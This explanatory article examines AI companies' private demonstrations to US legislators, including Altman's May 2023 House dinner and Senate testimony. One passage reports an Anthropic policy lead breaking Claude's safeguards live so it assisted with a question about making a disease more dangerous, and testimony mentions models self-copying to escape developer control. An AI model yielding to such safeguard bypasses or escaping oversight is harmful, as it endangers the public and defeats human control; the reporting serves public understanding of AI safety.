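# AI developers' private product demonstrations to legislators

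## What a private demonstration is and how it can influence a legislator

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have shown their products privately to American legislators since at least 2021, in congressional offices, in closed briefings and, in May 2023, at a dinner with members of the House of Representatives. The companies, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Any law on such models would apply to them first, so the people explaining the technology to Congress have a stake in what Congress does.

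### Demonstrations, briefings, hearings and tests

A private demonstration is a showing of a working AI product to legislators or their staff at an event closed to the public. A briefing is a meeting in which a company describes a model and answers questions, whether or not anyone runs the model. The two overlap because a company can run a model during a briefing, but it helps to distinguish what the audience watched from what it only heard. For example, a legislator might watch a model draft a speech and then hear that next year's model will do a speechwriter's whole job, which is a forecast from the people selling it.

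At a public hearing, the company's witnesses speak on the record, often beside witnesses who disagree with them, and anyone can read the transcript afterwards. Outsiders learn what happened at a private demonstration only if someone who was there tells them. An independent test differs even more from a private demonstration, because the testers have no stake in the result, choose the tasks, run the model many times on each, and report how often it failed.

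A demonstration is also easier to check if the public can already use the model. A sceptical aide who has seen a released product can go back to the office and type in the same request. With an unreleased model, meaning one the public could not use on the day the company showed or described it, the aide can only consult notes.

### Why legislators depend on developers

Legislators know less about most industries they regulate than the companies in them do. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from the premise that a legislator's office has limited time, staff and information and cares about many issues, while a lobbyist works on a few issues and knows them well. The office can normally also get information from executive agencies, constituents, Congress's support agencies or policy institutes.

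Most of those alternatives are unavailable when a model is unreleased. The developer has the model, employs the people who trained it and holds the results of its internal tests. A professor or a government laboratory can study the model only if the developer grants access, so a legislator may need the company's cooperation even to get a second opinion.

Legislators depend on developers for only some of what they need to know about AI, namely what a particular new model can do and how often it does it. Sarah West, who runs the AI Now Institute and once advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI, has called the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress "a convenient narrative" because it moves accountability from elected officials to the industry that profits. She is right about much of what a legislator needs to know, including how companies train models, what released models do and whom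 they have harmed. Congress can learn all of this without a developer in the room.

### Legislative subsidy

Political scientists had mostly explained lobbying either as a trade, typically campaign money for votes, or as persuasion. Neither easily explains why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists give these allies a legislative subsidy, meaning free expertise and work that make some causes easier to pursue than others. This help lets the office get more done without changing the legislator's aims.

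A hypothetical office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on AI. A lobbyist gives it the equivalent of 10 more hours, for example by writing a speech for it. On Hall and Deardorff's assumptions, the office divides the extra hours in its usual proportions, so AI gets one and everything else gets nine. An office that already spent 60 of its 100 hours on AI would give AI six of the extra hours. A lobbyist who wants progress on AI will therefore go to the legislator who already devotes more time to it.

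Lobbyists benefit even more from help that an office receives only if it also puts in work. For example, an aide might set aside other tasks to draft an amendment with the company's experts. Hall and Deardorff compare this kind of help to a matching grant and consider it the more realistic case. It makes each staff hour spent on AI more productive, which can draw hours away from other issues, such as housing or crop prices.

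They predict that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies and on allies with the most productive offices, such as committee leaders. Undecided members should get little attention and opponents none. After being lobbied, legislators who already cared about an issue should do more work on it, such as writing bills, offering amendments and questioning agencies, but their positions should hardly change.

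A private demonstration can work this way by giving a busy member a quick education, and the company's staff are available the next morning if the member wants help with a bill. But a legislator new to AI may have no settled aim for a company to subsidise, and a guest list full of undecided members would fit the theory poorly. Hall and Deardorff do allow for persuasion, but only when the legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely, and the outcome of that vote is in doubt. A newcomer to AI easily meets the first condition, though early in the life of an issue there is often no bill to vote on.

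### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and remedies lawmakers consider, and it can begin well before a legislator has a position. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed the standard model in 1984, and *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews it and its successors. Kingdon described three separate "streams": the recognition of problems, the development of solutions, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when the streams meet during a brief "policy window". People known as policy entrepreneurs try to bring the streams together.

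A demonstration suits a policy entrepreneur because, in one evening, a company can make a problem vivid and then propose its preferred remedy while the audience is still impressed. Khanal and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Signé, call the big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs". They argue that these companies push some issues ahead of others (the regulation of generative AI ahead of the ethics of AI, for instance), present their own platforms as the solution, and fund lobbying and research. The argument relies on those companies' control of digital infrastructure, so it applies less well to a company whose main asset is a model.

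It also matters that the demonstration is private. Signé reports a 2020 study by Johannesson and Qvist of how policy entrepreneurs shape a decision before anyone formally makes it, partly by controlling who takes part. A company that chooses the guests for a dinner also decides which critics to leave out.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) examines issues that never come up for decision. It defines "nondecision-making" as limiting actual decisions to "safe" matters by influencing the values, myths and procedures that a community takes for granted. In one example, drawn from a study of a small American town, school administrators had serious grievances. But most of the town's leaders were not professionals, rural values prevailed, and the town traditionally settled everything unanimously, so the administrators kept quiet and nobody had to vote their grievances down.

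Bachrach and Baratz concede that no one can observe a nondecision, since it is something that did not happen, but they argue that a researcher can still observe the unvoiced grievance and the bias that suppresses it.

Two remedies, pre-release approval and preemption, will come up repeatedly in the American debate over AI. Pre-release approval, of which licensing is one form, bars a developer from releasing a model until a public authority permits it. Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. If private demonstrations steer members of Congress toward remedies like these, members may spend less time on other questions, such as who pays when a model causes harm. An agenda-setting account predicts this narrowing. The account can be correct even if Congress passes nothing, because Signé and the scholars he reviews treat getting a proposal onto the agenda and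 getting it adopted as separate steps.

Agreement between a company and a legislature is weak evidence that the company influenced the legislature. Bachrach and Baratz borrow the "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political theorist Carl Friedrich. A president who sends Congress only bills that most members already like will see them all pass without having shown any power over Congress. Similarly, a developer that asks only for what members were already willing to give will get it without having shown any influence over them.

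### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Critics allege it freely, and Carpenter and Moss (2014) try to define it more strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They say capture occurs when the industry deliberately acts to turn regulation, repeatedly and "in law or application", away from the public interest and toward its own.

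That is a demanding standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture should state a view of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a significant part of it. An industry's satisfaction with a rule is weak evidence of capture, because companies can also benefit from good rules, accidents and mistakes.

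Carpenter and Moss give an example of people mistaking an expectation of influence for evidence of it. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, predicting that the federal railroad commission would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what one interested party expected. A developer's memo about the hoped-for effect of a dinner would likewise be good evidence of what the developer intended, but no evidence that the dinner succeeded.

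Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. Weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves some. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and they object to critics who conclude from any sign of industry influence that the government should stop regulating.

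A hypothetical case shows how legislative subsidy, agenda-setting and capture differ. A company shows a model to a committee, and a year later the chair introduces a licensing bill that the company supports. If the chair already wanted licensing and the company's experts made the bill easier to write, that is legislative subsidy. If the chair had been focused on privacy, or had no particular issue in mind, and took up licensing because of what the company showed and said, that is agenda-setting. Neither version is capture yet, because a bill is not regulation. Capture would require a licensing regime that served the company at the public's expense, for example by keeping out smaller competitors without making anyone safer, and evidence that the company had worked for that result.

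### What legislators gain

A private demonstration can influence a legislator in all these ways without anyone saying anything false. It can also be seen more favorably, because a member who watches a new model at work learns something true, possibly months before anyone could learn it elsewhere. That early knowledge matters because a legislature that waits for every product to reach the public will often legislate late.

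Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying in general helps an office do more for its constituents, and that lobbyists seldom try to deceive legislators because lying can ruin them on Capitol Hill. But they add that this help favours whoever can pay for it, so representation as a whole may suffer even when each legislator behaves properly. A frontier developer also has an advantage that money alone would not give it, since a critic with the same budget could not demonstrate the developer's unreleased model.

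The penalty for lying is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a presenter can engage in capability promotion (presenting what a model can do in a way that makes the audience value it more) without saying anything false. The presenter's omissions may matter more than their statements.

### Selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means showing true results chosen by someone with a stake in what the audience concludes. It need not involve bad faith. Terrence Ryan's *Driving Technical Change*, a guide for people promoting new tools at work, warns presenters that live demonstrations eventually fail and suggests keeping finished code or a screen recording of the full working process in reserve. This is sensible advice for the presenter, but it means the audience sees a success however often the model fails.

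Suppose a legislator thinks a model is equally likely to have a 90% or a 30% success rate at some task. The presenter runs the model once, live, with no selection beforehand, and it succeeds. A success is three times as likely at the higher rate (0.9/0.3), so the legislator should now put the chance that the model has the 90% rate at 75%, up from 50%.

Now suppose the presenter made ten independent attempts the day before and plays a recording of one that worked. The audience can infer only that at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. The probability of that is 1 − 0.1^10, or practically 1, for the stronger model and 1 − 0.7^10, or about 0.97, for the weaker one. The ratio drops to about 1.03 to 1, so the legislator's probability that the model is the stronger one should rise from 50% to about 50.7%.

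A success on the first try looks the same on screen as a success selected from ten attempts. A legislator who mistakes the selected recording for a first try will become 75% confident that the model is the stronger one, though the recording justifies almost no change in belief. Selecting from only two attempts lowers the likelihood ratio from 3 to about 1.9. If the presenter had shown all ten attempts and three had succeeded, the evidence would have favoured the weaker model by about 30,000 to 1.

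How much it matters that a recording was picked from ten tries depends on what the legislator wants to know. The recording shows that the model can do the task, at least under the conditions in which the presenter ran it. If the worry is that a criminal could use the model to break into a hospital's computers, one success in ten may be enough to act on, because the criminal can also try ten times. A legislator deciding whether the hospital should trust the model to read its scans needs to know the failure rate, and the recording gives almost no information about that. Similarly, a legislator who watches the model refuse one dangerous request, picked from ten tries, learns very little about how often it refuses.

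## OpenAI's showings to members of Congress, 2021 to May 2023

In 2021, well before OpenAI had a famous product, it sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show American legislators DALL-E, a model that makes images from written descriptions. The public account is a single sentence in The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). It comes right after remarks by Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of public policy at the time, so she is probably the source. The Times does not name the lawmakers or report who asked for the showing, and it leaves unclear whether Sutskever ran the model or brought finished pictures.

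OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021 with a gallery of sample images. The public could not use the model then, although the Times describes it as released that year. Ordinary users could first type in their own descriptions in 2022, with its successor, DALL-E 2. The lawmakers saw something almost nobody outside the company could check if Sutskever ran DALL-E live, or roughly what was already on OpenAI's website if he brought pictures.

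### Two breakfasts

The release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 led the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to visit Washington in person. Citing unnamed people who knew about the meetings, Albergotti (2023) reported in *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* that Altman held a round of them in the last full week of January. Altman explained what ChatGPT could and could not do, hoping to prevent misconceptions. He also told policymakers that OpenAI was on the path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think and understand about as well as a human brain.

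That last remark was a forecast that no demonstration in 2023 could have confirmed or refuted. Albergotti does not report that Altman demonstrated anything in these meetings, or say who requested them. He still thought the visit was useful, because the technology might soon force regulators to act quickly and they would be better off informed.

Also in January, possibly on the same trip, Altman spoke to members of Congress at an off-the-record breakfast arranged by the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation. The New York Times later reported that he took questions and "previewed" GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, which he said had better security features.

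OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to iiab.live's *GPT-4*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. OpenAI offered it only in a paid version of ChatGPT and, for software developers, through a waiting list, but Microsoft confirmed the same day that the free chat in its Bing search engine already ran on GPT-4. The members at the Aspen breakfast heard about GPT-4 about two months before its release, which makes the event the clearest case from this period of a company presenting an unreleased model to legislators.

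What the members saw is much less clear. "Previewed" could mean that Altman ran GPT-4 in front of them, showed them some saved answers, or only talked about it. The Times does not say which, or name anyone who was in the room. The claim about security would have been hard to demonstrate at a breakfast, because finding out whether one model resists misuse better than another requires trying to misuse both many times, and the members had no means of doing that in January.

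Altman also demonstrated ChatGPT to more than 20 lawmakers at a breakfast in the Capitol. The Times gives no date or host for it, but places it in a lobbying campaign that began weeks after ChatGPT's release. It is safer to count this breakfast separately from the Aspen Institute one, because the Times does not connect them and describes them differently. It mentions a rule against reporting and an unreleased model only for the Aspen breakfast, and gives the Capitol location, the headcount and a released product only for this one.

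If there were two demonstrations, only the guests at the Capitol could check afterwards what Altman had shown them, because they saw ChatGPT, which was public, while the other guests saw GPT-4, which was not.

### Private meetings in the spring of 2023

In March, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science, met Altman at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Altman, whom Lieu called "very direct", told him that AI could have a devastating effect on labour and cut the working week from five days to one. The Times does not report who proposed the meeting or that anyone ran a model during it.

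Going from five days to one cuts working time by 80%, far more than ChatGPT could have demonstrated that March. Altman was more reassuring in his public testimony to senators in May, when he predicted that there would eventually be more and better jobs, according to Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023). Both predictions can be true if the new jobs come after the damage, but a legislator who heard only one would have had a very different idea of what to prepare for than a legislator who heard only the other.

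Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, had also met Altman by the end of March. Warner's spokesperson told Axios that the senator had held talks with Altman, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry (*Who's schooling Congress on AI*, 2023). The talks covered possible regulation, forecasts of how the technology would develop, and national security. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia who was studying for a degree in machine learning, occasionally spoke with Altman. Beyer also consulted think-tank researchers and the chair of the government's National AI Advisory Committee.

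Altman returned in early May for a White House meeting with Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. On the same trip he discussed regulation and China's progress in AI with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. He is not reported to have demonstrated a product in these conversations either.

It is hard to tell whether Altman or the legislators sought the meetings. The New York Times reported that Altman initiated meetings, while Makanju said that he tried to accept as many as he could. Both accounts are probably true. Her policy team had only five people, and few technology companies had offered to send their chief executives to Congress in person without a threat of subpoena.

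### Microsoft, Google and IBM

Other companies were also sending executives to Congress, though reporters mostly described conversations rather than demonstrations. In February 2023 Microsoft announced that it was building a version of ChatGPT's technology into its Bing search engine. Within days a Microsoft executive was in Washington meeting members of Congress and other officials. *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse* (Goba, 2023) does not name the executive but reports that he called 2023 a year to be curious instead of judgmental. He also said that the United States was months, not years, ahead of China in AI, and that the government should think about how to stay ahead.

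Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made his own trip to see policymakers and the press in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. He may be the executive in Goba's article, but nothing confirms it. Neither report mentions anyone demonstrating the new Bing to a legislator, although it would have been easy to show.

Microsoft, which also visited members of Congress, was OpenAI's partner and had invested $13 billion in it. Smith told the Times that he and Altman commented on drafts of each other's memos and blog posts, and that the companies coordinated what they would say before the White House meeting in May. A member who heard much the same account of AI from Microsoft in February and from OpenAI in May might have taken the second as confirmation of the first, but it was weak confirmation because the companies shared a financial interest and consulted each other.

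Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, spent a week in Washington in March talking to policymakers, regulators and think tanks about "guardrails" for AI. Again, there is no report of a demonstration. That month, IBM took part in an introduction to AI for the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, a bipartisan group of House members. The event was meant to remedy a "clear lack of understanding" of AI in Congress, according to the invitation.

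IBM also had a commercial interest in the lessons it gave, and that interest was partly opposed to OpenAI's. Christopher Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told Axios that consumer products such as ChatGPT carried fundamentally different risks from IBM's work. He wanted rules that varied with the use, so that a chatbot's medical advice would get more scrutiny than its choice of a Greek restaurant. This kind of rivalry gives legislators some protection, because one company has a reason to point out what another leaves out. It does less for small AI companies and people outside the industry. A veteran technology lobbyist told Axios that smaller firms found it harder to get legislators to listen to them on AI than Google, IBM and Microsoft, which already had relationships in Washington.

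### Anthropic shows Claude failing

Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy team, demonstrated the company's chatbot, Claude, in a talk to legislators in the AI Caucus. In a comment that a colleague posted for him on the internet forum LessWrong in early 2023, Clark wrote that whenever he demonstrated the system, he also broke it to illustrate the safety problems. As he remembered it, he got around Claude's safeguards during this talk so that it went along with a question about making a disease more dangerous.

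Clark did not say when he gave the talk or who had invited him. Anthropic made Claude generally available to customers in March 2023, so the members may well have seen an unreleased model.

Reporters recorded no similar failure at OpenAI's showings, where the prompts that became public all produced successes. The failure shown to the caucus was still selective disclosure, because it was chosen in advance, but it showed that a determined person could get past the safeguards. The caucus could not learn from it how often that happened, or whether Claude's answer was any good, since few of the people watching would have been able to judge the biology.

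The broken safeguards also gave members a reason to support what Anthropic wanted. Clark said his team promoted better tests of AI systems' safety, government measurement and monitoring of AI, and more "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A member who had just watched Claude's safeguards fail would see the point of all three. Clark presented the team's advice as impartial and noted that it included facts unfavourable to Anthropic, as the demonstration did. But the demonstration also drew attention to a problem for which Anthropic had remedies ready.

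He was unusually open about Anthropic's long-term strategy. The company tried to accept every request from policymakers, whatever their rank. One reason he gave was that, as the stakes rose, policymakers would put more weight on the advice of companies that had "showed up" before there was a strategic reason to. Hall and Deardorff would expect a lobbyist to focus on strong allies and committee chairs. Anthropic's approach was closer to building a reputation with everyone, at a time when few legislators had settled views on AI and nobody could be sure who would matter.

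### Japan

In April 2023, on his first trip abroad after ChatGPT's launch, Altman met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo. Arab News reported that he then held a separate meeting at the headquarters of the governing Liberal Democratic Party. He told a group of the party's legislators there that Japan could play a significant role in adopting and using ChatGPT, according to Portal Político's *Gobierno nipón estudia aplicar la IA ChatGPT*. ChatGPT was already public, and neither outlet mentions him demonstrating it.

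The Tokyo trip was more openly commercial than the American meetings. Altman raised with Kishida the possibility of opening an OpenAI office in Japan, and he told reporters that he hoped to make the models better for Japanese language and culture. Kishida's chief cabinet secretary said that the government would consider using products like ChatGPT after examining the benefits and risks. The legislators in Tokyo therefore belonged to the party of a government that might become OpenAI's customer as well as its regulator. Italy had just temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy, so a friendly reception from another large democracy was useful to the company.

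Altman then toured 17 cities, meeting the French president, the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission. All three head governments or executive bodies, and reports of the meetings do not describe a demonstration to a parliament.

### The dinner of 15 May 2023

The largest private demonstration of the period was in the Capitol on the evening of Monday 15 May 2023. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, hosted it with Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican who became Speaker of the House that October. Both then held junior leadership posts as vice chairs of their parties in the House. NBC News' *House members to host bipartisan dinner with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* described a closed-door, members-only event after the evening's votes. Lieu had given NBC News the invitation, and more than 50 members had accepted beforehand.

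The hosts advertised the evening differently. Lieu said it was meant to educate members. Johnson spoke of an "unprecedented threat" to humanity as well as extraordinary potential, and wanted Congress to act before it was too late.

Lieu already supported regulating AI. That January he had introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT at his request, that called on Congress to regulate AI, and had argued in the Times for a dedicated agency to do so. In February he was working on a bill for a commission that would recommend how to regulate AI, which he planned to follow up once he and his colleagues felt "smart enough to know what we're talking about". He fits Hall and Deardorff's description of an ally whom a lobbyist assists. Most of the guests do not obviously fit it, since Lieu wanted them to attend because they had something to learn.

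The dinner was also part of a wider effort. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (Goba, 2023) described Altman's visit as the latest attempt by House leaders to teach members about AI. Kevin McCarthy, who was Speaker at the time of the dinner, had taken members to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a crash course in 2022. In April 2023, the leadership had two MIT professors, Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry, brief the whole House in what members called an "AI 101 course". Experts and congressional staff told Goba that a law regulating AI could pass within six months to a year, so people in Washington had reason to think that anyone teaching members about AI that spring might influence the law.

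About 60 House members attended, roughly one in seven. They ate a buffet of roast chicken, potatoes and salad while Altman demonstrated ChatGPT on a big screen and took questions. The New York Times reported that the event lasted two and a half hours, and Axios reported "more than two hours".

Lieu gave the Times two of the prompts. Altman first typed, "Write a bill about naming a post office after Representative Ted Lieu." He then asked for a speech in which Johnson would introduce that bill. Lieu found the answers convincing, and remembered chuckles and raised eyebrows. Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus had published much the same story three weeks earlier in the Washington Post article *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause 'harm to the world'*. Their source, a guest who would not be named, also said that Altman showed the members various ways they could use ChatGPT themselves.

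The choice of task was clever entertainment because it teased both hosts, had a Republican honour a Democrat, and made a joke of the members' own work. But it was an easy test. Naming a post office is about as simple as legislative drafting gets, since Congress does it constantly, the bills are short and formulaic, and poor wording hurts nobody. A speech praising a colleague is no harder, because it only has to sound right. The guests could see that ChatGPT wrote fluently and fast, but they could not learn from these two prompts how it handled a bill that interacts with existing law, or how often it stated falsehoods just as fluently.

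Altman typed the prompts in front of the members of Congress, which is better evidence of what the model could do than a recording. Nobody has reported whether he rehearsed or whether any guest got to choose a prompt, but this hardly matters because the model was public. It is unclear from the reports whether he used GPT-4 or the older model in the free version of ChatGPT, but by May the public could use either.

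Some people on Capitol Hill were already using ChatGPT. Lieu had used it to write his resolution, and a spokesperson for a group of centrist House Democrats told Axios that the title of an AI policy panel at the group's March retreat also came from ChatGPT. The dinner gave such users access to Altman more than a first look at his product.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, had made the best argument for demonstrations that February. Goba quotes him as saying that legislators need to use AI themselves to regulate it. The dinner only partly met that need, because Altman did the typing. A person who watches an expert use a tool misses the experience of having it fail for no obvious reason and then deciding whether to trust its next answer.

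### What the guests reported

Two typed requests take only a few minutes, and the dinner lasted over two hours. Even if Altman ran many more, the guests must have spent much of the time asking questions and listening to the answers. Zakrzewski and her colleagues' source mentioned a more serious conversation about how policymakers could ensure the United States leads the world in AI. Reporters got details of the harmless part of the dinner, including the salad, but almost nothing else about the discussion that bore on the law became public.

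Most of what became public was flattering. In *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*, Fung (2023) quotes an unnamed guest who described the members as "riveted" and the demonstration as a source of "much amusement". Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who co-chaired the AI Caucus, said that members were learning a great deal. She found Altman forthcoming and saw nothing menacing about him.

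These reports show that the dinner happened, roughly how many people came, and that Altman demonstrated ChatGPT. They are weaker evidence of its effect than the number of articles suggests. Fung's anonymous guest and the Washington Post's may be the same person, and either may be Lieu, who organised the dinner and had good reason to call it a success. Only two of the roughly 60 attendees, Lieu and Eshoo, spoke under their own names, and bored or sceptical guests had little reason to contact a reporter.

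Eshoo's remark was a judgement of Altman's character, made after an evening with the head of a company whose products Congress might regulate. He may well have been as open as she thought, but she could learn little from his manner about how ChatGPT would behave when millions of people used it, and even less about the models OpenAI would build next.

### The briefings and Warner's dinner on 16 May

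Altman testified at a public Senate hearing the next morning. That afternoon he met privately again, this time with McCarthy, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries and members of the AI Caucus. Zakrzewski and colleagues call this a "private huddle", while CNBC (2023) calls it a speaking event that McCarthy attended. It was probably the visit House leaders had arranged as part of their series.

Altman also briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the country's spy agencies. The New York Times reported that this briefing covered the security risks of AI, but the same article also mentions a briefing on ChatGPT that month for dozens of members of the Intelligence Committee and the House AI Caucus. The committee has fewer than 20 senators, so "dozens" must include the House members, and the Times may have combined the afternoon's two sessions. ChatGPT was public, but no account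 describes Altman running it at either session.

In the evening Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, hosted Altman and more than a dozen other senators at a steakhouse on Capitol Hill. The Times reports that Altman spoke there and quotes Warner expressing a lot of respect for him. It does not mention a product demonstration, so the dinner appears to have been a private talk, unlike the House members' dinner, which was a demonstration.

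By early June Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, nearly a fifth of the 535, according to lawmakers and the Biden administration. The 60 members who attended a single House dinner could account for more than half of that total.

### Criticism of the dinner

Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, told Fung that it seemed very bad for the head of a company to present a "magic show" to the people who would regulate it, just before a hearing on how to do so. She added that politicians must resist the urge to be impressed.

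Bender's comparison is only half right, because the dinner guests, unlike the audience at a magic show, could go home and repeat what they had seen. It better describes the January breakfast, where Altman presented a model that his listeners had no way to try. But Bender was right about the urge to be impressed. Being able to check ChatGPT afterwards protects only the people who do it, and a good evening leaves people with less reason to check.

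Safiya Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles who studies discrimination in search engines, told CNBC that the lawmakers at the dinner seemed "deeply influenced" to appreciate Altman's product. She did not attend and based her view on what members said afterwards. Their praise partly supports her view, but it comes from the few guests who chose to talk.

In an article that the AI Now Institute excerpted, Sarah West took the senators' friendliness towards Altman at the hearing as a sign of how effective intimate events like the dinner had been. But the dinner guests were members of the House, so any effect ChatGPT had on the mood that Monday night was on different people. West's explanation works better for Altman's earlier private talks with congressional leaders, though there are simpler explanations for the senators' friendliness. Altman had come willingly and asked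 for regulation, and many senators regretted having left social media alone for so long.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, worried that lawmakers were now "primed" by their talks with industry leaders, and said they could have asked the companies last. Her criticism is not quite fair to the House, because McCarthy's trip to MIT and the briefing by its professors both came before the dinner. About a dozen senators had also heard from Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, earlier in May.

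Her objection is stronger if it concerns the subjects covered as well as the dates. Don Bacon of Nebraska, a Republican who attended the MIT professors' briefing, said it gave him a good description of the complexities of how AI processes information. That would have helped him follow Altman's demonstration, but not judge who might lose from the product. Mitchell wanted Congress to hear from people who audit AI systems, and Noble wanted it to hear from community organisations and people whom such systems had already harmed. Some critical researchers had been talking to the government about AI, CNBC found, though with much less press attention and perhaps never in front of 60 members at once.

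## Warnings and promotion in OpenAI's 2023 message to Congress

Little of what Altman told House members over dinner became public, but the next morning he testified under oath before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), is the best guide to how he combined warnings about AI with promotion of OpenAI. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience known for criticising current AI, testified alongside him.

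### Risks and benefits

Altman gave his best-known warning, that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", only after prompting. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, mostly with optimism. Marcus then told the senators that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman replied that his worst fear was the industry causing "significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways.

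Altman said GPT-4 would automate some jobs entirely. He was especially worried that models could manipulate people and feed them disinformation one on one, with an election due the next year. He agreed that AI could let a drone choose its own target. He also wanted tests for whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, or help someone create a new biological agent.

He made equally large claims for the benefits, saying that AI could improve nearly every aspect of life. He said OpenAI was working towards tools that might one day help cure cancer, though he admitted that its current ones could not. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) has a long section on satisfied customers, including the bank Morgan Stanley, the payments company Stripe and the government of Iceland. It also describes a pool installer with dyslexia who credited an email tool built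 on OpenAI's technology with helping him win a $260,000 contract.

Altman's 2023 message to Congress describes OpenAI's customers before the risks. Most of the risks appear in a section on OpenAI's safety work, each followed by what the company was doing about it. After raising the risk of false statements, for example, Altman wrote that GPT-4 was 40% more likely to produce factual content than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. He did not give the underlying rates, so the improvement could have been from 50% to 70% or from 10% to 14%. The figure came from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4.

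The one absolute figure he gave, also from OpenAI's report, was that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content the company prohibited. If the model complied with 1% of such requests, someone who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100).

Sometimes a single answer served as both reassurance and promotion. When Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, worried about AI designed to hold people's attention, Altman said that OpenAI did not depend on advertising and would love people to use its products less because it was short of chips. He was telling the senators both that OpenAI had no motive to hook its users and that it could barely keep up with demand.

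### What Altman asked for

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards that a model would have to meet before release, and audits by independent experts.

Altman's written requests were milder. In them, he asked the government to "consider" licensing or registration for the most capable models, a process for experts to update safety standards, and international cooperation, but did not mention a new agency. At the hearing, Marcus was the first witness to propose one. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then asked Altman whether he agreed that an agency was the simplest solution, and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had introduced a bill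 for a digital regulator the year before. Unless Altman had pressed for an agency in private, he was endorsing an idea that some senators already liked.

It was unclear which models would need a licence. Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for models approaching artificial general intelligence. This would have exempted everything OpenAI was selling. But when Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed him for a threshold, Altman's suggestions included a model that could influence a person's beliefs or behaviour. Marcus had already told the senators about an unpublished study in which language models with opinions changed their users' views, so this threshold might have covered models already on the market. Altman was improvising and had asked to send Ossoff a more careful answer later.

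He made several such offers, promising Kennedy details of the safety tests and recommendations of people who could run the agency. Such help is a legislative subsidy, and he offered it on the public record. It would have let OpenAI help define which models the law covered and suggest who should enforce it.

### The case for iterative deployment

Altman defended OpenAI's continued release of a technology he warned was dangerous by explaining iterative deployment to Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. Under this approach, a developer releases imperfect models in stages so that society can adapt. In his written testimony, he added that a developer cannot anticipate every use, abuse or failure of a model, so it has to learn from how people actually use it. Altman thought it better to do so while models were still weak. Releases also gave the public and Congress time to understand the technology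 and decide what rules it needed. He contrasted this approach with building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once".

The argument has some merit. Several senators came to the hearing with examples from their own use of ChatGPT, which they could not have done if OpenAI had not released it. But a company can also use the argument to present each product launch as a contribution to safety.

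Marcus offered another alternative to Altman's. He distinguished research from release on a massive scale, and suggested that a company might release a model to one million or ten million people before offering it to 100 million. He wanted outsiders to review the model's safety before it reached the larger number. This is also iterative deployment, but the developer does not decide alone when to expand the release.

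OpenAI released models less gradually than Altman's written testimony implied. He wrote that the company released them cautiously to "gradually larger groups of people", and it had tested GPT-4 for more than six months. But Microsoft's Bing was already running GPT-4 for the public on the day OpenAI announced the model.

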